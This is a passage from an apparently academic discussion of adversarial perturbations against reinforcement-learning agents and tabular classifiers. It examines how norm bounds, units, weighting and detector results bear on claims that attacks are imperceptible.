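| Adversarial training | 17.9 | 16.1 | −10.2 |

Adversarial training lowers the score by about 2 points in an ordinary game and raises it by about 36 in a game under FGSM, so it raises the average score if more than about 5% of games are under attack. Against AAT it adds only 11 points, which raises the break-even point to about 15%, assuming the attacker had equal access to both agents. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for image classifiers, in which one defence is worth having only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

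### Readings that are not images

The objection about attackers has less force when a bound describes sensor error, because it then doesn't matter whether a person would notice the change. If a manufacturer guarantees that an angle sensor is accurate to within half a degree, an l_infinity bound describes the possible errors exactly, and a certificate over that bound shows that the agent acts correctly despite the worst of them.

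For this to work, the bound has to suit each reading's units. Suppose one error shifts the cart's measured position by 5 centimetres and another shifts the pole's measured angle by 0.02 radians (about 1.15 degrees). Each error changes only one reading, so the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms of that error are equal.

| Units | Size of position error | Size of angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.05 | 0.02 |
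| Metres and degrees | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Centimetres and radians | 5 | 0.02 |

A bound of 0.1 allows both errors in the first row, only the position error in the second and only the angle error in the third, even though the errors are the same in every row. The same problem arises with prices. A bound of one dollar lets an attacker change the price of a $5 share by 20% but the price of a $500 share by only 0.2%, so a percentage bound would make more sense.

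A norm bound can model sensor error if each change is divided by that sensor's own maximum error, because a bound of 1 then means "within specification" for every reading. The usual method is to divide each reading by how much it normally varies, which removes the units but doesn't account for the sensor's accuracy. If the cart's position typically varies by a metre and its sensor is accurate to a millimetre, a normalised bound of 0.3 allows an error of 30 centimetres, 300 times what the sensor would produce.

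#### Weighting columns by importance

Some tables of numbers do have human readers. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a bank customer who gives false details to get a loan. A loan officer is likely to check the customer's income carefully but pay little attention to the number of pets. Ballet and colleagues therefore multiply the change r_j in each column by a weight v_j, which is larger for columns that matter more to the expert, and take the norm of the result:

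d(r) = ‖(v₁r₁, v₂r₂, …, v_nr_n)‖

On four credit data sets, they compared an attack that keeps this weighted norm small with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest unweighted change. The weighted attack's changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's by the plain l_2 norm, but smaller by the weighted norm on every data set. The weighted attack fooled the classifier almost 95% of the time, except on one data set, where it succeeded 86% of the time.

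If the weights are right, the larger change is the less noticeable one. But Ballet and colleagues based the weights on how strongly each column correlates with the outcome, which is only a guess at what an expert would check, and no loan officer took part in the experiment. The attack was also designed to keep the weighted norm small, so its low scores on that norm are unsurprising. The results are better evidence that classifiers rely on columns that should hardly matter than evidence that an expert would miss the changes.

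The weights don't remove the problem of units either. A correlation is the same whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars, but the number for a change in income is 1,000 times larger in dollars. The columns therefore still need a common scale. Ballet and colleagues also keep each column within the range found in the data. This rules out a negative age but allows a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, which a loan officer would probably notice.

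### What recent papers report

Some recent papers still treat a smaller norm as evidence of stealth. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present AdapAM, which attacks a team of agents by picking one to mislead at each step. They state that a smaller l_infinity distance makes a perturbation more imperceptible. They also ran a detector, so this claim can be checked. The detector's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it catches, so a low score is good for the attacker. The table averages their results over eight games and navigation tasks.

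| Attack | l_infinity distance | F1 score of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Lin | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| AMCA | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| MASafe | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| AMI | – | 0.74 |

AdapAM has the smallest perturbations and is the hardest to detect, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim about their own attack. The results don't support the general rule that smaller perturbations are harder to detect, because Lin has smaller perturbations than AMCA in all eight tasks but is easier to detect in all of them. MASafe alters every agent's observations, which may explain why it is so easy to detect, but the l_infinity distance doesn't count how many agents are affected. AMI controls an agent's actions directly, so it has no perturbation to measure, but the detector still catches it fairly well.

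These results make sense because the detector flags unusual actions without using the observations. A tiny perturbation that makes an agent do something bizarre will stand out, while a large one that leads to a plausible mistake may not. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how common attacks were in the test. If half the cases were attacks, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

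He et al. check their claim of stealth more thoroughly. They set an l_2 bound of 1.5 for Atari and 2.0 for a football game, and say these bounds keep the changes imperceptible to the human eye. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 2.0 is just enough to delete the four-pixel white ball from the simplified game frame. But they also report SSIM, the mean squared error and the results of two detectors run on the altered observations. In Pong, the detectors flagged 45% and 35% of the frames altered by AAT, compared with 83% and 77% of those altered by FGSM.

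The extra measures show differences that the norm alone would miss. AdvRL-GAN, an attack that creates its perturbations with an image generator, had a much larger mean squared error than AAT, but its changes looked natural by SSIM and the detectors flagged slightly fewer of its Pong frames (43% and 34%). He and colleagues report the share of altered frames that the detectors flagged but not the false-alarm rate. If false alarms were rare, even a detector that flagged 35% of altered frames would probably reveal the attack within seconds.
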